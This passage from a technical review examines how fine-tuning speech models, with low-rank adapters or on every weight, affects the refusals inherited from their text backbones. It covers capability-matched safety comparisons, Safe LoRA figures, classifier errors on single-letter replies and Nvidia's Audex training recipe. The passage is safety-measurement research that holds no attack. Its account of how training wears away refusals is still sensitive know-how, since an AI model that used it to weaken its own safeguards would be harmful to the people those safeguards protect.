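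Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters directly, but for adding refusals, and found that full fine-tuning reduced reasoning ability more. Their result suggests that training all the weights disturbs more of what a model already knows. It leaves open whether full fine-tuning on speech would also disturb refusals, because speech training doesn't aim at refusals.

We can't tell from an adapter's limited rank whether it would remove more or fewer refusals than full fine-tuning, because refusals seem to depend on so few directions that even a rank-8 adapter can change them. A full fine-tuning update spread over many directions might put a smaller share of its norm into those few, but it could also put more there, since full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the update's direction.

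### Comparing at equal capability

Comparing full fine-tuning with adapters under identical settings would not be fair. A learning rate that suits an adapter can be far too high for training all the weights, and after the same number of steps one model may have learned the speech tasks while the other has learned little. An undertrained model may keep its refusals because it hasn't changed much.

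In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model does its new task before they measure safety, because developers choose settings this way in practice. Otherwise, researchers end up comparing arbitrary settings. As an example, they point to the studies of Safe LoRA, the repair method of Hsu and colleagues, and SaLoRA, the method of Li and colleagues, which differ in the layers they adapt, the rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful questions and the judge.

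Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets, using adapters of rank 16 or 64 on either the query and value matrices or all linear layers. After each of five epochs, they tested each model on its new task and on 1,840 unsafe prompts. They used Llama Guard 3 to classify replies as harmful or not. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics.

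| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% |

The safest version of Safe LoRA learned almost none of the mathematics, so the most accurate version is the fair one to compare with plain LoRA. It did nearly as well on the task and gave fewer than half as many harmful replies, so Safe LoRA still did better on mathematics, though by a smaller margin than the safest version suggests. On a set of science questions, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of the same model was about 4 points less accurate than plain LoRA and gave harmful replies to 6.72% of prompts, compared with 3.62% for plain LoRA.

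Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only LoRA and Safe LoRA, but the argument for comparing methods at equal transcription ability also applies to LoRA and full fine-tuning. Suppose a builder trains one backbone in both ways on the same recordings. After 1,000 steps, the adapter version has a word error rate of 12% and refuses 85 of 100 harmful requests, while the fully trained version has a word error rate of 5% and refuses 70. LoRA appears to protect refusals. But if the adapter version needs 4,000 steps to reach 5% and by then refuses only 60, full fine-tuning would have preserved more refusals at equal transcription ability.

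The builder would need to save copies of both models throughout training and plot refusals against capability for each. A single measure of capability may not be enough, because SALMONN transcribed well long before it could answer a spoken question, and a model's refusals could differ considerably between those two points. The comparison should therefore also include accuracy on spoken questions. If one method never reaches the other's best result, the builder should compare them at the highest level that both can reach.

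SALMONN and Qwen-Audio-Chat come close to meeting this condition. In *Speech-IFEval*'s results, their scores on all four speech tasks are within about 4 points of each other, and so are their instruction-following rates. But they started from different backbones, and similar final scores don't make up for that. A researcher would have to start from the same instruction-tuned model both times and measure its refusals before training.

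Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that could affect speech models. Training on multiple-choice questions led some models to answer every prompt, including harmful requests, with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter cannot help anyone do harm. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the apparent rate of harmful replies rose from 27.01% to 48.74% after such training. The researchers recommend catching nonsensical replies by measuring perplexity, here how improbable the replies are under a small language model.

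Roh and colleagues trained speech models on answers as short as a year or a single letter, and also scored the replies with a classifier, so some of the harmful compliance they measured could be similar fragments. Reading a sample of replies from the runs with the highest rates would show how common these are. Any comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning needs the same check, because the method that fits short answers more closely would produce more fragments and might look more dangerous than it is.

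### Training every weight without losing text ability

Nvidia offers the best counterexample to the idea that full fine-tuning must damage a backbone. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*, describe Audex, which understands and generates both speech and other sounds. Its backbone is Nemotron-Cascade-2, a text model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The recipe has four main parts:

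1. Start from the text model as it was after supervised training on text, before reinforcement learning.
2. Train only the new components, a small connector and the vectors for audio tokens, with the backbone frozen.
3. Unfreeze the whole backbone and train it on audio generation mixed with text examples, then add transcription, translation and questions about audio. The audio encoder stays frozen throughout.
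4. Run several rounds of reinforcement learning on text alone, including one based on human preferences.

Supervised text examples account for 303 billion of Audex's roughly 478 billion training tokens, or 63%. Qwen-Audio-Chat's training also included some text, but Nvidia had the text data it had used to train Audex's backbone, so Audex continued to train on material the backbone had already learned.

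The table compares the finished Audex with the finished text model on typed tasks.

| Test | Text backbone | Audex |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| Quality of replies to users (ArenaHard) | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics (IMO AnswerBench) | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 50.2 | 48.2 |
| Finding facts in a text of a million tokens | 99.0 | 83.4 |

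Kong and colleagues describe this as marginal or no regression, which is fair for most of the tests. But one of Audex's two clearest losses was in following instructions, at about 6% of the backbone's score. SALMONN lost much more, 50%, on a different test with recordings. Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that also handles speech, also lost far more than Audex against its text counterpart, with its IFBench score falling from 62.2 to 52.4. Since refusals and instruction following come from the same later stages of text training, a loss in instruction following is the most important to monitor.

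The final scores also don't show what the audio training did by itself. Audex scored 52.4 on IFBench after its last audio stage, and 78.0 after the first round of reinforcement learning on instructions. The 52.4 may partly reflect the early text checkpoint that Nvidia started from, so it doesn't prove that audio training caused a loss. But about a third of Audex's final score came from the text-only reinforcement learning after the audio training. Refusals might follow the same course, with the recipe restoring some of them instead of preserving them all. This makes no difference to a user of the finished model, but a builder who copied only the mixing of text and audio would miss the gain from reinforcement learning.

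Mixing text into the training did not preserve every ability. Nvidia also tried a shorter recipe that trained the model on text and audio together in one supervised stage. The resulting model matched the longer recipe's on most text tests and had an identical IFBench score, but it found facts in a text of 256,000 tokens only 6.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the longer recipe. Training can therefore ruin one ability and leave many others intact, so good scores on mathematics and knowledge don't guarantee that refusals survived.

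Kong and colleagues report only one result on harmful requests, a safety score of 99.6 out of 100 for Audex on a spoken version of AdvBench. But Audex transcribes a spoken request and then responds to the transcript as text, so the score reflects how it handles text requests after transcription. They give no score for the text backbone, so we can't tell whether refusals rose or fell. The test is also too easy to separate the models well, since all ten in their comparison scored between 97.2 and 100. Phi-4-Multimodal, which has an adapter in a frozen backbone, and Kimi-Audio both scored 100.
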